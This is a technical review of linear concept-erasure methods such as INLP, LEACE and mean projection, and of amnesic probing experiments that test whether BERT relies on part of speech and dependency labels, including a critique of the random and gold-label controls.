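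Accuracy on another task can stay high despite a great deal of damage to the representation. When Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiment with a BERT model fine-tuned to predict professions, removing 100 dimensions with INLP lowered accuracy only from 85.12% to 84.98%. Similarly, Saillenfest and Lemberger report that on tweets, deleting one of 300 dimensions with LEACE lowered accuracy on the main classification task by 0.1 points, while deleting 175 with their own nonlinear eraser lowered it by only 1.7. The vectors contained enough redundant information to preserve accuracy on one task, but they may contain less for word prediction, which has about 30,000 possible answers.

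### Why refitting hides the difference between LEACE and mean projection

Refitting a classifier also hides damage that erasure would do to a frozen network. LEACE and mean projection (or full-rank SAL) delete the same space, so a linear classifier refitted without a penalty on large weights performs equally well after either one.

In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) compared LEACE and SAL in Llama language models without refitting anything. They used prompts such as "the plumber wanted that" and gave each profession two scores. The stereotype score measures how strongly people associate the job with men, and the factual score measures how strongly the word itself indicates a man, as "waiter" does and "waitress" does not. They erased the stereotype score from the last layer and estimated how each score affected the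 odds of "he" over "she" as the next word.

Both erasers nearly removed the effect of stereotypes. A one-point rise in the stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.6 to 4.0 before erasure and by 0.80 to 0.88 after it, where 1 would mean no effect. The table shows the same figures for the factual score, which neither eraser was meant to affect.

| Model | Before | After SAL | After LEACE |
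|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 |

LEACE did less damage in all three models, although it deleted the same information. It fills in what it can predict from the surviving dimensions, and the frozen output layer can use that. Even so, LEACE weakened the factual effect considerably in Llama 3 8B. SPLINCE preserves the covariance with the factual score by design, but this doesn't guarantee that a frozen model will behave as before. In both Llama 2 models, SPLINCE made the factual effect stronger than it had been originally.

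### What part of speech and dependency labels share

Some of the loss in these experiments is unavoidable because dependency labels and parts of speech overlap heavily. Nearly every word with the dependency label "determiner" also has the tag "determiner", and subjects are mostly nouns and pronouns. Removing one property therefore also deletes part of the differences between the class means of the other.

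A short calculation shows how much of a dependency label survives when LEACE or mean projection erases c-pos. Let μₜ be the mean of all words with tag t, and μₜⱼ the mean of those that also have dependency label j. Let qₜⱼ be the share of label-j words that have tag t. After erasure by a matrix P, all tags have the same mean, so the mean of label j differs from the overall mean by

Σₜ qₜⱼ P(μₜⱼ − μₜ).

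Only differences within a tag appear in this sum. If the words labelled "determiner" are exactly the words tagged "determiner", then μₜⱼ equals μₜ and the label's mean becomes the same as the mean of all other words. Subject nouns and object nouns can remain separate because they share a tag, so erasing the tag removes the difference between them only to the extent that it happens to lie in the deleted space.

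An eraser fitted to dependency labels could in principle erase c-pos completely, because it removes up to 40 dimensions, which is enough to cover all 11 that separate the coarse tags. An eraser fitted to c-pos removes at most 11 dimensions, so if the means of the 41 dependency labels differ along 40, at least 29 of those remain and a linear probe can still detect the labels.

A small example shows the cost of even a minimal edit. Suppose half of all words are nouns and half are verbs, 40% of the nouns are subjects, and no verbs are. One coordinate is 1 for nouns and 0 for verbs, and a second is 1 for subjects and 0 for other words. The mean of the nouns is (1, 0.4) and the mean of the verbs is (0, 0), so the direction to delete is slanted and includes some of the subject coordinate. What survives, up to scaling, is the second coordinate minus 0.4 times the first:

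- 0.6 for subject nouns
- −0.4 for other nouns
- 0 for verbs

Nouns and verbs now have the same mean. A linear regression predicting whether a word is a subject had an R² of 1 before erasure and has an R² of 0.75 afterwards. The loss of 0.25 is the squared correlation between being a noun and being a subject. The same rule holds for any two binary properties that the representation encodes exactly and linearly, with either LEACE or mean projection.

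Among words that are not subjects, the surviving number still separates nouns from verbs. He and colleagues prove that this is an instance of a general trade-off. If two binary properties are correlated, an eraser that achieves linear guardedness for one must either remove all linear information about the other or leave the first detectable among examples that share a value of the second.

The largest damage they measured was in chest X-rays. They erased the presence of a chest tube and tested how well classifiers could still detect a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with such tubes. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After LEACE, the AUROC fell from 0.907 to 0.731 for a linear classifier, but only from 0.918 to 0.897 for a small neural network. Most of the information remained, but in a form that a linear classifier could not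 use. The linear result is more relevant at BERT's last layer, where little more than a single matrix follows the erasure.

He and colleagues recovered most of the loss with a variant that removes only the differences within each diagnosis, which brought the linear AUROC back to 0.865. The same idea could protect dependency labels while erasing part of speech within each label. But part of speech would remain linearly decodable through its association with the labels, so researchers running an amnesic test could no longer assume that the eraser had removed it.

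### When LEACE does little harm

LEACE can be nearly harmless when the erased property has little to do with the task. He and colleagues tested 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces and found that erasure reduced the performance of linear classifiers mainly when the two attributes were strongly associated. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) used LEACE to remove a text's source or language from document embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole documents. Performance on benchmark tasks unrelated to the fitting data did not fall.

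The edited vectors did much better on some tasks. In one multilingual search test, the share of documents whose nearest neighbour was the matching document in the other language rose from 0.18 to 0.83. Erasure improved the result by removing differences between languages that had dominated the distances, not by adding information. A rise in performance therefore doesn't prove that an eraser left everything else intact, and a fall doesn't prove that it removed the right thing. Fan and colleagues also warn that the projection changes the geometry of any remaining content that depends on the erased property, as dependency labels depend on part of speech.

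LEACE can also leave in place information that a researcher meant to remove. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) fitted LEACE to erase language identity from the vectors of three language models. A linear classifier became much worse at identifying the languages used for fitting, but it still recognised six others, including German and Swahili, almost 100% of the time. LEACE had erased only the distinctions between the languages in its labels. Similarly, an eraser fitted to 12 coarse tags is not designed to remove the difference between singular and plural nouns, and up to 33 of the 44 dimensions that separate the fine tags can remain.

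### Whether probes make the overlap worse

The losses described so far come from correlations in the data, and no eraser can avoid them entirely. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that trained probes add an avoidable loss. They assume the most favourable case, in which some coordinates contain only the property to be erased, others contain only information for the main task, and the first group is enough to predict the property perfectly. They prove that a probe trained to maximise its margin will still use the task coordinates if those coordinates help to separate the few examples closest to its boundary.

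Suppose the first coordinate measures how noun-like a word is and the second its position in the sentence. The noun closest to the boundary is at (1, 1) and the closest verb is at (−1, −1). They are 2 apart along the first coordinate and about 2.8 apart along the diagonal. If all other words lie far enough from the boundary, the probe uses the diagonal, even though position is unnecessary and may be unrelated to part of speech among those other words. After INLP deletes the diagonal, the remaining direction still mixes the two coordinates. Later rounds can't separate them, and enough rounds can delete the whole representation.

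To test this, Kumar and colleagues built classifiers that did not rely on the property. They trained one to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, using examples that either all contained negation words such as "nobody" and "never" or all lacked them. Erasing negation should therefore not have changed its predictions. But whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used to fit the eraser, INLP eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. Under the same conditions, accuracy fell below 60% on two Twitter datasets, with gender and race as the erased properties.

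Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In a synthetic dataset whose two labels agreed 80% of the time, accuracy began to drop at about the seventh round. By then, changing the supposedly erased property in the text shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, although the classifier had ignored that property before erasure. Someone running an amnesic test would have concluded from the drop in accuracy that the original classifier relied on the property.

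Kumar and colleagues expect any removal method based on a probe to fail in similar ways. Mean projection and LEACE avoid part of the problem because they use class means instead of a probe's boundary. If position has the same average for nouns and verbs, the difference between the means contains no position, wherever the closest examples lie. Both methods also remove only one dimension for a two-valued property, so they can't go on to delete the other dimensions. But if negation and contradiction are correlated, the class means for negation also differ in the contradiction coordinates, and both methods will delete a direction that mixes the two. They would have damaged Kumar's classifiers too, though probably much less than INLP did.

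Canby and colleagues agree that such damage occurs but argue that researchers can measure it. They also point out that the earlier critics tested only linear removal and did not test a pretrained model on the task it already performs. Their method uses separate classifiers, called validation probes, for the erased property and for properties that should survive. They train the probes on different data from the eraser's, after discarding examples until the properties are independent. If the properties were correlated, a probe for a property that should survive might rely on the erased property, and its predictions would change after erasure even if the property it was meant to detect were intact.

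For each property that should survive erasure, Canby and colleagues compared the validation probe's predicted probabilities before and after erasure and divided the change by the largest change possible. Selectivity is one minus this ratio. If a probe gives "plural" a probability of 90% for some noun before erasure and 60% afterwards, the change is 0.3 and the largest possible change is 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 0.67. They applied this measure to INLP and RLACE, but not to LEACE or mean projection.

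A validation probe detects damage only to the properties it was trained on, and its accuracy may also drop after a harmless change of format, because it was trained on unedited vectors. The number of a subject and the number of another noun in the sentence are easy to make independent, since all four combinations are common, but part of speech and dependency labels are much harder. If nearly all words labelled "determiner" are also tagged "determiner", no selection of examples can make the two independent without dropping that label. A less ambitious check would erase c-pos, train a new probe for dependency labels within each tag, and compare its accuracy with that after removing the same number of random dimensions. Nobody seems to have published this measurement for BERT.

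## Testing whether BERT relies on syntax, with each eraser

An amnesic test measures how erasure affects BERT's own task, predicting words. Before erasure, BERT-base correctly predicts 94.12% of the unmasked words in the English treebank. Erasing dependency labels lowered this accuracy by 87 percentage points in the original INLP experiment, but by only 7 with LEACE. Researchers use two controls to judge how much of the loss comes from the missing syntax. Both controls have flaws, and one of them probably changed the conclusion about INLP.

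### How the two controls work

The random control checks whether the property's directions matter more than arbitrary ones:

1. Count the directions that the eraser collected, for example 738.
2. Draw the same number of random vectors, each with 768 numbers.
3. Build the orthogonal projection that deletes all of them.
4. Apply it to the original representations and let BERT predict the words.

The property counts as important only if erasing it lowers accuracy more than this random deletion does. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also set randomly chosen coordinates to zero and got the same results.

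The gold-label control checks whether the missing property is enough to explain the loss:

1. Erase the property.
2. Give each label its own vector of 32 numbers, with random starting values. Append the vector for the token's correct label to its representation, which now has 800 numbers.
3. BERT's matrix for scoring words accepts only 768 numbers, so extend it with random weights for the other 32.
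4. Train the label vectors and the extended matrix to predict words, with the rest of BERT frozen.

If accuracy returns to its original level, the missing labels can account for the damage.

### Results for unmasked words

The table gives the percentage of words that BERT predicted correctly after erasure at its last layer. Each random control deletes as many directions as the eraser above it.

| | dep | f-pos | c-pos |
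|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 94.12 | 94.12 | 94.12 |
| INLP, original study | 7.05 | 12.31 | 61.92 |
| Random control | 12.31 | 56.47 | 89.65 |
| INLP, 2025 rerun | 8.74 | 14.60 | 72.95 |
| Random control | 4.67 | 4.86 | 90.21 |
| Mean projection | 79.49 | 65.39 | 86.87 |
| Random control | 93.98 | 93.85 | 94.05 |
| LEACE | 86.82 | 70.96 | 90.18 |
| Random control | 93.71 | 94.01 | 93.95 |

All three erasers lower BERT's accuracy for all three properties, but mean projection and LEACE lower it much less than INLP does. BERT still gets 87% of words right after LEACE erases dependency labels, whereas someone using INLP would conclude that it can predict almost nothing without them.

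Accuracy depends only on whether BERT's top choice is correct, so both studies also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much BERT's probabilities change across the whole vocabulary. The divergence ranks the erasers in the same order as accuracy does. For dependency labels, it is 7.97 after INLP in the rerun, 0.89 after mean projection and 0.34 after LEACE.

The order of the properties by harm also depends on the eraser. INLP does the most harm when it erases dependency labels, whereas mean projection and LEACE do the most harm when they erase f-pos. Elazar and colleagues declined to rank the properties because INLP removes a different number of directions for each. In their results, the order also changes if the loss is measured from the random control instead of from 94.12%: the loss is then 44 points for f-pos, 28 for c-pos and 5 for dependency labels.

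LEACE makes the comparison fairer because it deletes similar numbers of dimensions for dep (at most 40) and f-pos (at most 44), though only 11 for c-pos. LEACE's loss per dimension is 0.18 points for dep, 0.53 for f-pos and 0.36 for c-pos, which would rank dep last. This is only a rough correction, because losses may not add up evenly across dimensions.

As expected, f-pos matters more than c-pos, since erasing the fine tags also erases the coarse ones. Erasing coarse tags with LEACE loses 4 points and erasing fine tags loses 23, so most of the loss comes from distinctions within the coarse tags, such as singular and plural nouns. BERT's input includes the word in this setting, so some of the loss probably comes from confusing forms like "key" and "keys" rather than from any use of syntax.

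The studies' results also differ for INLP, which did more harm than its control for all three properties in the original study but only for c-pos in the rerun. Mean projection and LEACE always did more harm than their controls, by 4 to 28 points.

The rerun's figures come from single runs, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps of this size. The random controls for mean projection and LEACE delete the same number of directions, so they are two draws of the same control, and they never differ by more than 0.3 points. INLP is less stable, with two c-pos results 11 points apart on the same model and treebank. Both studies tested only BERT-base on English, so the results may not hold for other language models.

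### Results for masked words

With the word masked, BERT has to work it out from context and gets 56.98% right.

| | dep | f-pos | c-pos |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 56.98 | 56.98 | 56.98 |
| INLP, original study | 4.67 | 6.01 | 33.28 |
| Random control | 4.67 | 24.69 | 54.55 |
| INLP, 2025 rerun | 16.96 | 13.94 | 33.29 |
| Random control | 9.24 | 4.67 | 54.29 |
| Mean projection | 44.61 | 34.20 | 48.56 |
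| Random control | 56.70 | 56.69 | 56.87 |
| LEACE | 48.20 | 37.60 | 50.44 |
| Random control | 56.54 | 56.58 | 56.74 |

For masked words, erasing f-pos again does more damage than erasing dep under mean projection and LEACE. But LEACE removes a larger share of BERT's correct predictions than it does for unmasked words: 15% rather than 8% for dep, 34% rather than 25% for f-pos, and 11% rather than 4% for c-pos. This makes sense if syntax helps BERT more when it has to guess the word. The difference isn't visible with INLP, which destroyed about 92% of the correct predictions for dep in both settings in the original study.

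Erasing part of speech affects some words more than others. The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy BERT lost on different kinds of words after c-pos erasure. A negative number is an improvement.

| | INLP, original | INLP, rerun | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiners | 65.7 | 79.4 | 67.7 | 67.7 |
| Conjunctions | 73.7 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 60.0 |
| Pronouns | 37.1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
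| Particles | 77.7 | 44.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adpositions | 35.9 | 21.7 | 0.0 | −8.7 |
| Nouns | 8.7 | 16.2 | 5.1 | −0.9 |
| Verbs | 11.7 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Every eraser harms BERT's predictions of determiners and conjunctions far more than its predictions of nouns and verbs. Knowing that a missing word is a determiner leaves only a few candidates in English, whereas knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands. Elazar and colleagues found that after erasure BERT often replaced function words with content words, for example "and" with "rotate". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before erasure and 3,982 times after.

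The rerun's columns rest on very little data. Its percentages are what one would get from 34 determiners, 9 particles and 5 conjunctions. The results for determiners agree well across erasers and with the larger original sample, but the complete absence of an effect on particles could easily be an accident. (The rerun's baseline accuracies, such as 54% for nouns, suggest that these words were masked as well.)

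Elazar and colleagues also erased one distinction at a time, such as determiners versus all other words, using 60 rounds of INLP for each. Accuracy fell to 51.04% for determiners but only to 55.79% for nouns and 55.60% for verbs. Deleting random directions left accuracy between 56.05% and 56.49%, so erasing the noun or verb distinction lowered it only slightly more.

### Why the random control was unfair to INLP

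Elazar and colleagues built the random control on the assumption that each round of INLP lowers the rank of the data by the number of classes. In practice INLP's directions overlap and random ones do not, so the control removes more dimensions. For dependency labels in the rerun, INLP left 110 dimensions and the control should have left none. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues do not give the rank after random deletion, so this is an inference, but two of their other results support it:

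- **Cosine similarity:** If every random direction removes a dimension until none are left, the cosine between the original and edited vectors should be about 0, 0.06 and 0.83 for 779, 765 and 240 directions. The measured values are −0.04, 0.05 and 0.83. An orthogonal projection can't produce a negative cosine, so the −0.04 is probably rounding error in vectors that should be zero.
- **Word prediction:** The control for dep scored 4.67%. BERT had exactly the same accuracy in the original masked run that removed all information. It is presumably what BERT gets by predicting the same word every time.

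A fair control would have kept 110 random dimensions. Nobody seems to have run it, but the existing random controls show roughly what its result would have been. The table combines these controls from both studies for unmasked words.

| Random directions deleted | Dimensions left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 756 | 94.05 |
| 45 | 723 | 93.85 |
| 240 | 528 | 90.21 |
| 264 | 504 | 89.65 |
| 585 | 183 | 56.47 |
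| 738 | 30 | 12.31 |
| 765 | 3 | 4.86 |
| 779 | 0 | 4.67 |

Accuracy should rise with the number of dimensions left, so a control with 110 dimensions should score between 12.31% and 56.47%. INLP's 8.74% for dep is below that range. For f-pos, INLP left 122 dimensions and scored 14.6%, near the bottom of the range. Linear interpolation between the two nearest controls gives about 39%.

The evidence is clearer with masked words. INLP left 335 dimensions for dep and 320 for f-pos, and BERT scored 16.96% and 13.94%. In the original study, BERT scored 24.69% with only 93 random dimensions left. In all four comparisons that INLP lost in the rerun, it would probably have done more harm than a control that removed the same number of dimensions. If the published ranks are too low, as their starting values seem to be, a fair control would keep even more dimensions, which would strengthen the evidence.

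Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude from the failed controls that INLP can't establish a causal link for dep and f-pos. The conclusion is right, but the control is poor evidence for it. Doing more harm than random deletion would show that INLP's directions are important to BERT, but not that syntax is the reason.

In its BERT experiment, *LEACE* uses a random control with 18 dimensions. This suits the LEACE method, which removes 17, but is far too weak for INLP, which removes 360, so the comparison makes INLP look better than it should.

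### What a better control would match

Matching the rank is not enough if an eraser deletes most of the representation. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) ran INLP on small models trained on artificial tasks, such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. Jiang removed one direction at a time and compared the result with that of removing random subspaces of the same dimension.

To erase bracket depth from a Transformer layer, INLP deleted 100 of the layer's 128 dimensions. The model lost 93% of its above-chance accuracy, but it also lost 59% when 100 random dimensions were deleted. With only 32 dimensions deleted, the losses were 83% for INLP and 4% for random deletion, which is much stronger evidence that the model relied on the erased subspace. Jiang therefore recommends comparing properties at the same number of deleted dimensions, and keeping that number low enough that random deletion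 does little damage.

Elazar and colleagues published a similar test for masked words, plotting accuracy after every round of INLP. Accuracy fell much faster with INLP than with the random control, well before INLP had removed most of the representation. The control was matched to INLP by number of directions rather than by rank, but random directions remove at least as many dimensions, so the mismatch can only have made the gap look smaller.

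A control can also match the rank and still delete much less of the representation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which deletes a subspace from a language model during fine-tuning, acknowledges this problem with its control. A random subspace with k of d dimensions contains only about k/d of the vectors' squared length, whereas the subspace under study contained much more. The comparison therefore could not show whether that particular subspace mattered or whether deleting any subspace the model uses heavily would have had the same effect.

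The random controls for mean projection have the same weakness. Deleting 41 random directions removes about 5% of the squared length of BERT's vectors. Mean projection for dep removes about 31%, since the cosine between the original and erased vectors is 0.83, so it would not be surprising if mean projection did more harm.

The published figures allow a stricter comparison. Removing 31% of the squared length at random requires deleting about 240 directions, and BERT still scored 90.21% after that in the rerun, compared with 79.49% after mean projection. For f-pos, mean projection removes about 36% of the squared length, the same amount as deleting 276 random directions. Deleting 264 random directions left BERT at 89.65%, compared with 65.39% after mean projection.

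For c-pos, deleting about 132 random directions removes as much squared length as mean projection does. Elazar and colleagues deleted 133 random directions in their named-entity test, which used a different set of texts, and accuracy fell by 1.4 points. Mean projection lowered accuracy by 7.3 points. So for all three properties, mean projection lowers accuracy more than a random control matched for squared length, even though the control deletes several times as many dimensions.

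Erasing a random subspace is a weak control, because BERT may make little use of most directions. A stronger control is to erase labels unrelated to syntax. Elazar and colleagues did this by assigning words to arbitrary classes and erasing those classes with INLP. Accuracy fell faster than when erasing random directions, but more slowly than when erasing real syntactic properties.

They did not consider this a suitable control, because erasing arbitrary groups of words removes information about word identity, which BERT needs for its task. But erasing part of speech also removes such information, which is why the comparison is useful. Nobody appears to have repeated it with LEACE, which would need only new class means and a new cross-covariance matrix.

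### Phrase boundaries and the problem of small effects

The original study also found that BERT did not seem to need phrase boundaries. A linear probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, and with 83% accuracy whether it ended one. Yet BERT's accuracy rose slightly when INLP erased these properties from unmasked words, from 94.00% to 94.21% after erasing phrase starts and to 94.32% after erasing phrase ends. The random controls scored 93.75% and 93.86%, respectively. Elazar and colleagues concluded that BERT does not use phrase boundaries at this point, and suggested that it may use them in earlier layers.

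The result holds only partly for masked words. Erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.71% to 56.89%, and erasing phrase ends lowered it to 56.19%. The random controls lowered it less, to 57.46% and 57.27%. These effects are small, but they suggest that BERT makes some use of phrase boundaries when it has to guess the word.

Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, question whether a null result of this kind means anything. They used models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, on examples built so that the answer depends on only two features: how the swapped words are related (a dog is a kind of animal), and whether the context allows a more general word to replace a specific one. For example, "I have a dog" implies "I have an animal", but "I don't have a dog" does not imply "I don't have an animal".

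Erasing both features together with INLP raised one RoBERTa model's accuracy by 0.3 points from 79.8%, although it should have ruined the answers. Erasing the answer itself, treated as a property with its own labels, lowered that model's accuracy by only 1.6 points, but lowered a second RoBERTa model's by 16.5. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that INLP removes too few dimensions to have an effect when a property has only two or three classes. They also point out that deleting a few random directions never lowers accuracy, so the random control can't help interpret such a result.

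The number of directions deleted can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because it also matters which ones are deleted. In the BERT rerun, mean projection deleted only 12 directions for c-pos and lowered accuracy by 7 points, while deleting 12 random directions lowered it by less than 0.1 points.

Incomplete erasure seems a better explanation for the RoBERTa result. After INLP erased the answer, a linear probe could recover it only about 41% of the time, but the model still answered correctly 78% of the time. The model must have used information that the linear probe could not recover. RoBERTa's standard classifier has a nonlinear layer after the point of erasure, which could make this possible.

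This weakens the null result for phrase boundaries but does not overturn it. Less nonlinear processing can follow BERT's last layer than its earlier layers, but picking the highest-scoring word is itself a nonlinear step. The safest reading is that BERT can predict a word already in its input without linearly decodable phrase boundaries at its last layer.

The rerun left out phrase boundaries and named entities. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues expected little effect from either, which is reasonable for phrase boundaries but not for named entities. Erasing named entities with INLP lowered accuracy on unmasked words from 94.00% to 83.14%, compared with 92.56% for the random control. It is an open question whether an eraser that changes the representations less would also have this effect.

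### Why mean projection does more harm than LEACE

Mean projection and LEACE delete the same space, but BERT loses 14.6 points on dep after mean projection and 7.3 after LEACE. The loss is smaller after LEACE because it fills in the deleted part's average and a prediction of that part from the surviving part.

If w is the vector of weights that BERT uses to score a word, and k is what LEACE fills in, the word's scores after the two erasures differ by

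w · k.

The difference disappears only if w is at a right angle to k. Holstege and colleagues state more generally that a frozen classifier makes the same predictions after two such erasers only if its weights are at right angles to every difference between the erasers' outputs. Neither eraser takes BERT's word weights into account, so there is no reason to expect this condition to hold.

The earlier four-point example shows the effect on a single score. The representation was (X₁, X₁ + Z), where Z was the label to erase. Suppose a frozen model scores some word by adding the two coordinates, which gives 2X₁ + Z. After LEACE, the representation is (X₁, X₁) and the score is 2X₁, so only Z is missing. After mean projection, the representation is (X₁, 0) and the score is X₁, so half of the 2X₁ term is missing too. The mean squared error in the score is 1 with LEACE and 2 with mean projection.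 If the model could retrain after mean projection, it would double its weight on X₁ and also produce a score of 2X₁.

Both methods remove the same linear information, so the additional loss from mean projection doesn't measure how much BERT relies on dependency labels. About half of mean projection's effect on dep comes from how it edits the representations. The share is smaller for f-pos, where the loss is 28.7 points with mean projection and 23.2 with the other method.

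Some of the gap may come from the missing average. Its absence shifts each word's score by the same amount at every token, which could raise some words' scores above others' throughout the text. The published comparison does not include a version of mean projection that restores the average.

LEACE's 7.3 points are also an imperfect measure of how much BERT relies on syntax, because dependency labels share information with other properties and some syntax may remain in nonlinear form.

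### What the gold labels restore

The table shows BERT's accuracy after researchers added the correct labels to the erased representations and retrained the prediction step.

| | dep | f-pos | c-pos |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unmasked words (94.12 before erasure)** | | | |
| INLP, original study | 73.78 | 92.68 | 97.26 |
| INLP, 2025 rerun | 87.06 | 92.23 | 96.56 |
| Mean projection | 96.75 | 96.81 | 96.80 |
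| LEACE | 96.58 | 96.83 | 96.79 |
| **Masked words (56.98 before erasure)** | | | |
| INLP, original study | 20.46 | 59.51 | 66.49 |
| INLP, 2025 rerun | 61.95 | 63.97 | 64.63 |
| Mean projection | 64.72 | 66.95 | 65.09 |
| LEACE | 64.41 | 66.80 | 64.78 |

Many of these figures are higher than BERT's original accuracy because the control does more than restore the erased information. It supplies the correct labels, whereas BERT had only its own imperfect representation of them, and the retrained prediction step can adapt to this particular treebank. Elazar and colleagues found that adding labels and retraining without any erasure raises accuracy by three to four points.

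For unmasked words, full recovery therefore means about 97–98%, not 94.12%. Mean projection and LEACE come within about one and a half points of that range for every property. For dep, INLP falls at least ten points short in the rerun and more than twenty in the original study, so it must have removed information that the labels could not replace. For c-pos, INLP recovers almost as well as the others, even though it lowered accuracy by 21 points in the rerun, compared with only 4 for LEACE. The gold-label control evidently fails to detect a good deal of unnecessary damage.

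Retraining is the likely reason. In the rerun, BERT's accuracy after INLP erased dep was 8.74%, but it rose to 87.06% with labels and a retrained prediction step. In the original masked run for dep, where INLP had removed all other information, the labels raised accuracy only from 4.67% to 20.46%, which is roughly their effect on their own. Most of the recovery in the rerun must therefore come from the retrained step learning to identify words from the dimensions that INLP left.

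Retraining also explains why mean projection and LEACE never differ by more than 0.4 points here. They delete the same space, and retraining hides their remaining differences. The gold-label control therefore can't show which of the two does less harm to a frozen BERT.

Full recovery is even harder to define when words are masked. Telling the model that the hidden word is a determiner rules out most other words, so accuracy can exceed 56.98% even if the eraser has destroyed much other information. In the rerun, INLP left fewer than half of the dimensions for f-pos, and the model still reached 63.97% accuracy with the labels.

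Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also report how much accuracy rises when they restore the labels, but their starting points are misleading. To make room for the labels, they had to drop a block of layers from the prediction step. Without labels or retraining, this reduced version gets 0.11% of words right after LEACE erases dep, while the intact version gets 86.82%. The reported rise of 96 points therefore comes mostly from repairing the prediction step.

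Two more runs would make the gold-label results easier to interpret. One would retrain the same prediction step on the erased representations without gold labels, to measure how much accuracy retraining alone recovers. The other would retrain it on the original representations with gold labels, for each property and with words both masked and unmasked, to measure how high accuracy can go without erasure.

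## Erasing part of speech layer by layer and in every layer at once

To find where BERT uses part of speech, researchers erase it from a layer before the last, let the remaining layers run as usual, and measure word prediction at the end. Erasing it only at the last layer can't show this. Researchers reached different conclusions with INLP and LEACE. A more drastic test is to erase part of speech at every layer, which is practical only with an eraser that removes few dimensions.

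### Where erasure does the most harm

*LEACE* reports a single-layer test on BERT-base with unmasked words and 18 coarse tags. Each run edited one layer. As described earlier, 20 rounds of INLP lowered the rank by 360 and still left a probe above the majority guess, while LEACE lowered it by 17. (Since 360 is exactly 20 times 18, it may be the number of directions, and the true drop in rank may be smaller.)

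LEACE changed BERT's accuracy and loss only mildly up to layer 8 and did the most harm at layer 11. INLP did the most harm at layer 6. The INLP result alone would suggest that BERT uses part of speech in the middle of the network, whereas the LEACE result suggests a layer near the end. The paper favours layer 11, because INLP removes hundreds of dimensions and can do harm for reasons other than the loss of part of speech.

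The random control deletes only 18 dimensions, far fewer than INLP, so we can't use it to tell whether INLP's peak has anything to do with part of speech. Deleting 360 random dimensions might also do the most harm at layer 6. Jiang found that the damage from random deletion can be large and depends on the task. With 256 random directions deleted from one 768-dimensional layer, Pythia-160M, a small language model, lost 42% of its above-chance accuracy at tracking bracket depth, but only 2% at tracking whether the number of ones in a string was odd or even.

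Elazar and colleagues had already run INLP layer by layer, with a control that deleted the same number of random directions. They measured how much more harm INLP did than the control. For c-pos with unmasked words, the difference was largest at layer 11, at 41 percentage points.

| Study | Eraser | Tags | Random directions in control | Most harmful layer, unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LEACE* | LEACE | 18 | 18 | 11 |
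| *LEACE* | INLP | 18 | 18 | 6 |
| Elazar and colleagues | INLP | 12 | As many as INLP | 11 |

The choice of eraser alone therefore doesn't explain the move from layer 6 to layer 11. Two INLP studies of the same model disagree, and the one that subtracted a large random control agrees with LEACE. The control is probably the main reason they disagree, but the studies also differ in their tags and in when they stopped INLP.

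Elazar and colleagues also report that erasure improved word prediction at some layers. But they plotted the difference from a random-deletion control, which removes more dimensions, so an apparent improvement may only mean that the control harmed prediction more than erasure did.

With masked words, c-pos mattered most around layer 3 and again at layer 12. Phrase boundaries mattered most in the middle layers, at layers 5 and 7 for phrase starts and layer 6 for phrase ends. This somewhat supports the suggestion that BERT uses phrase boundaries before its last layer. The masked setting is arguably more informative because BERT was trained on masked words, but nobody appears to have repeated the layer-by-layer test in this setting with LEACE.

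### How part of speech comes back

BERT may use part of speech at an early layer even if erasing it there does little harm, because later layers can rebuild it. Elazar and colleagues tested this by erasing c-pos at one layer and training new probes on all the later ones. With unmasked words, erasure at any of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 points, while erasure in the second part of the network lowered it by 17 to 46 points.

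LEACE's mild effect up to layer 8 fits this pattern. The effect peaks at layer 11, possibly because too few layers remain to rebuild part of speech, rather than because BERT uses it most there.

In the masked setting, after erasure at layer 2, probes on the later layers scored only 32.7% to 42.1%, against 31.76% for always guessing the most common tag. Word prediction suffered most around layer 3. In both settings, erasure seems to do the most harm where BERT can't undo it. INLP may also have destroyed other information that BERT would have needed to rebuild the tags, so these figures don't isolate the effect of erasing part of speech.

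Later layers can recover erased part-of-speech information in several ways. In the unmasked setting, a later layer can still use the identity of the word "door" to compute that it is a noun. Elazar and colleagues did not edit BERT's special tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text, so attention could also bring information back from those tokens.

A layer can also turn nonlinear information into linear information. Suppose half of all words are nouns and half are verbs, and a layer has two coordinates:

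- The first is 1 for nouns and −1 for verbs.
- The second is 0 for nouns and either 2 or −2, equally often, for verbs.

LEACE sets the first coordinate to zero. It leaves the second unchanged, because its average is 0 for both classes. If the next layer computes the absolute value of the second coordinate, the result is 0 for nouns and 2 for verbs, and a linear probe can separate the two classes again.

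*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that a layer can selectively correct part of what the previous layer contributed, mostly in the first two-thirds of a model. Erasing a property at one layer could therefore change what the next layer corrects.

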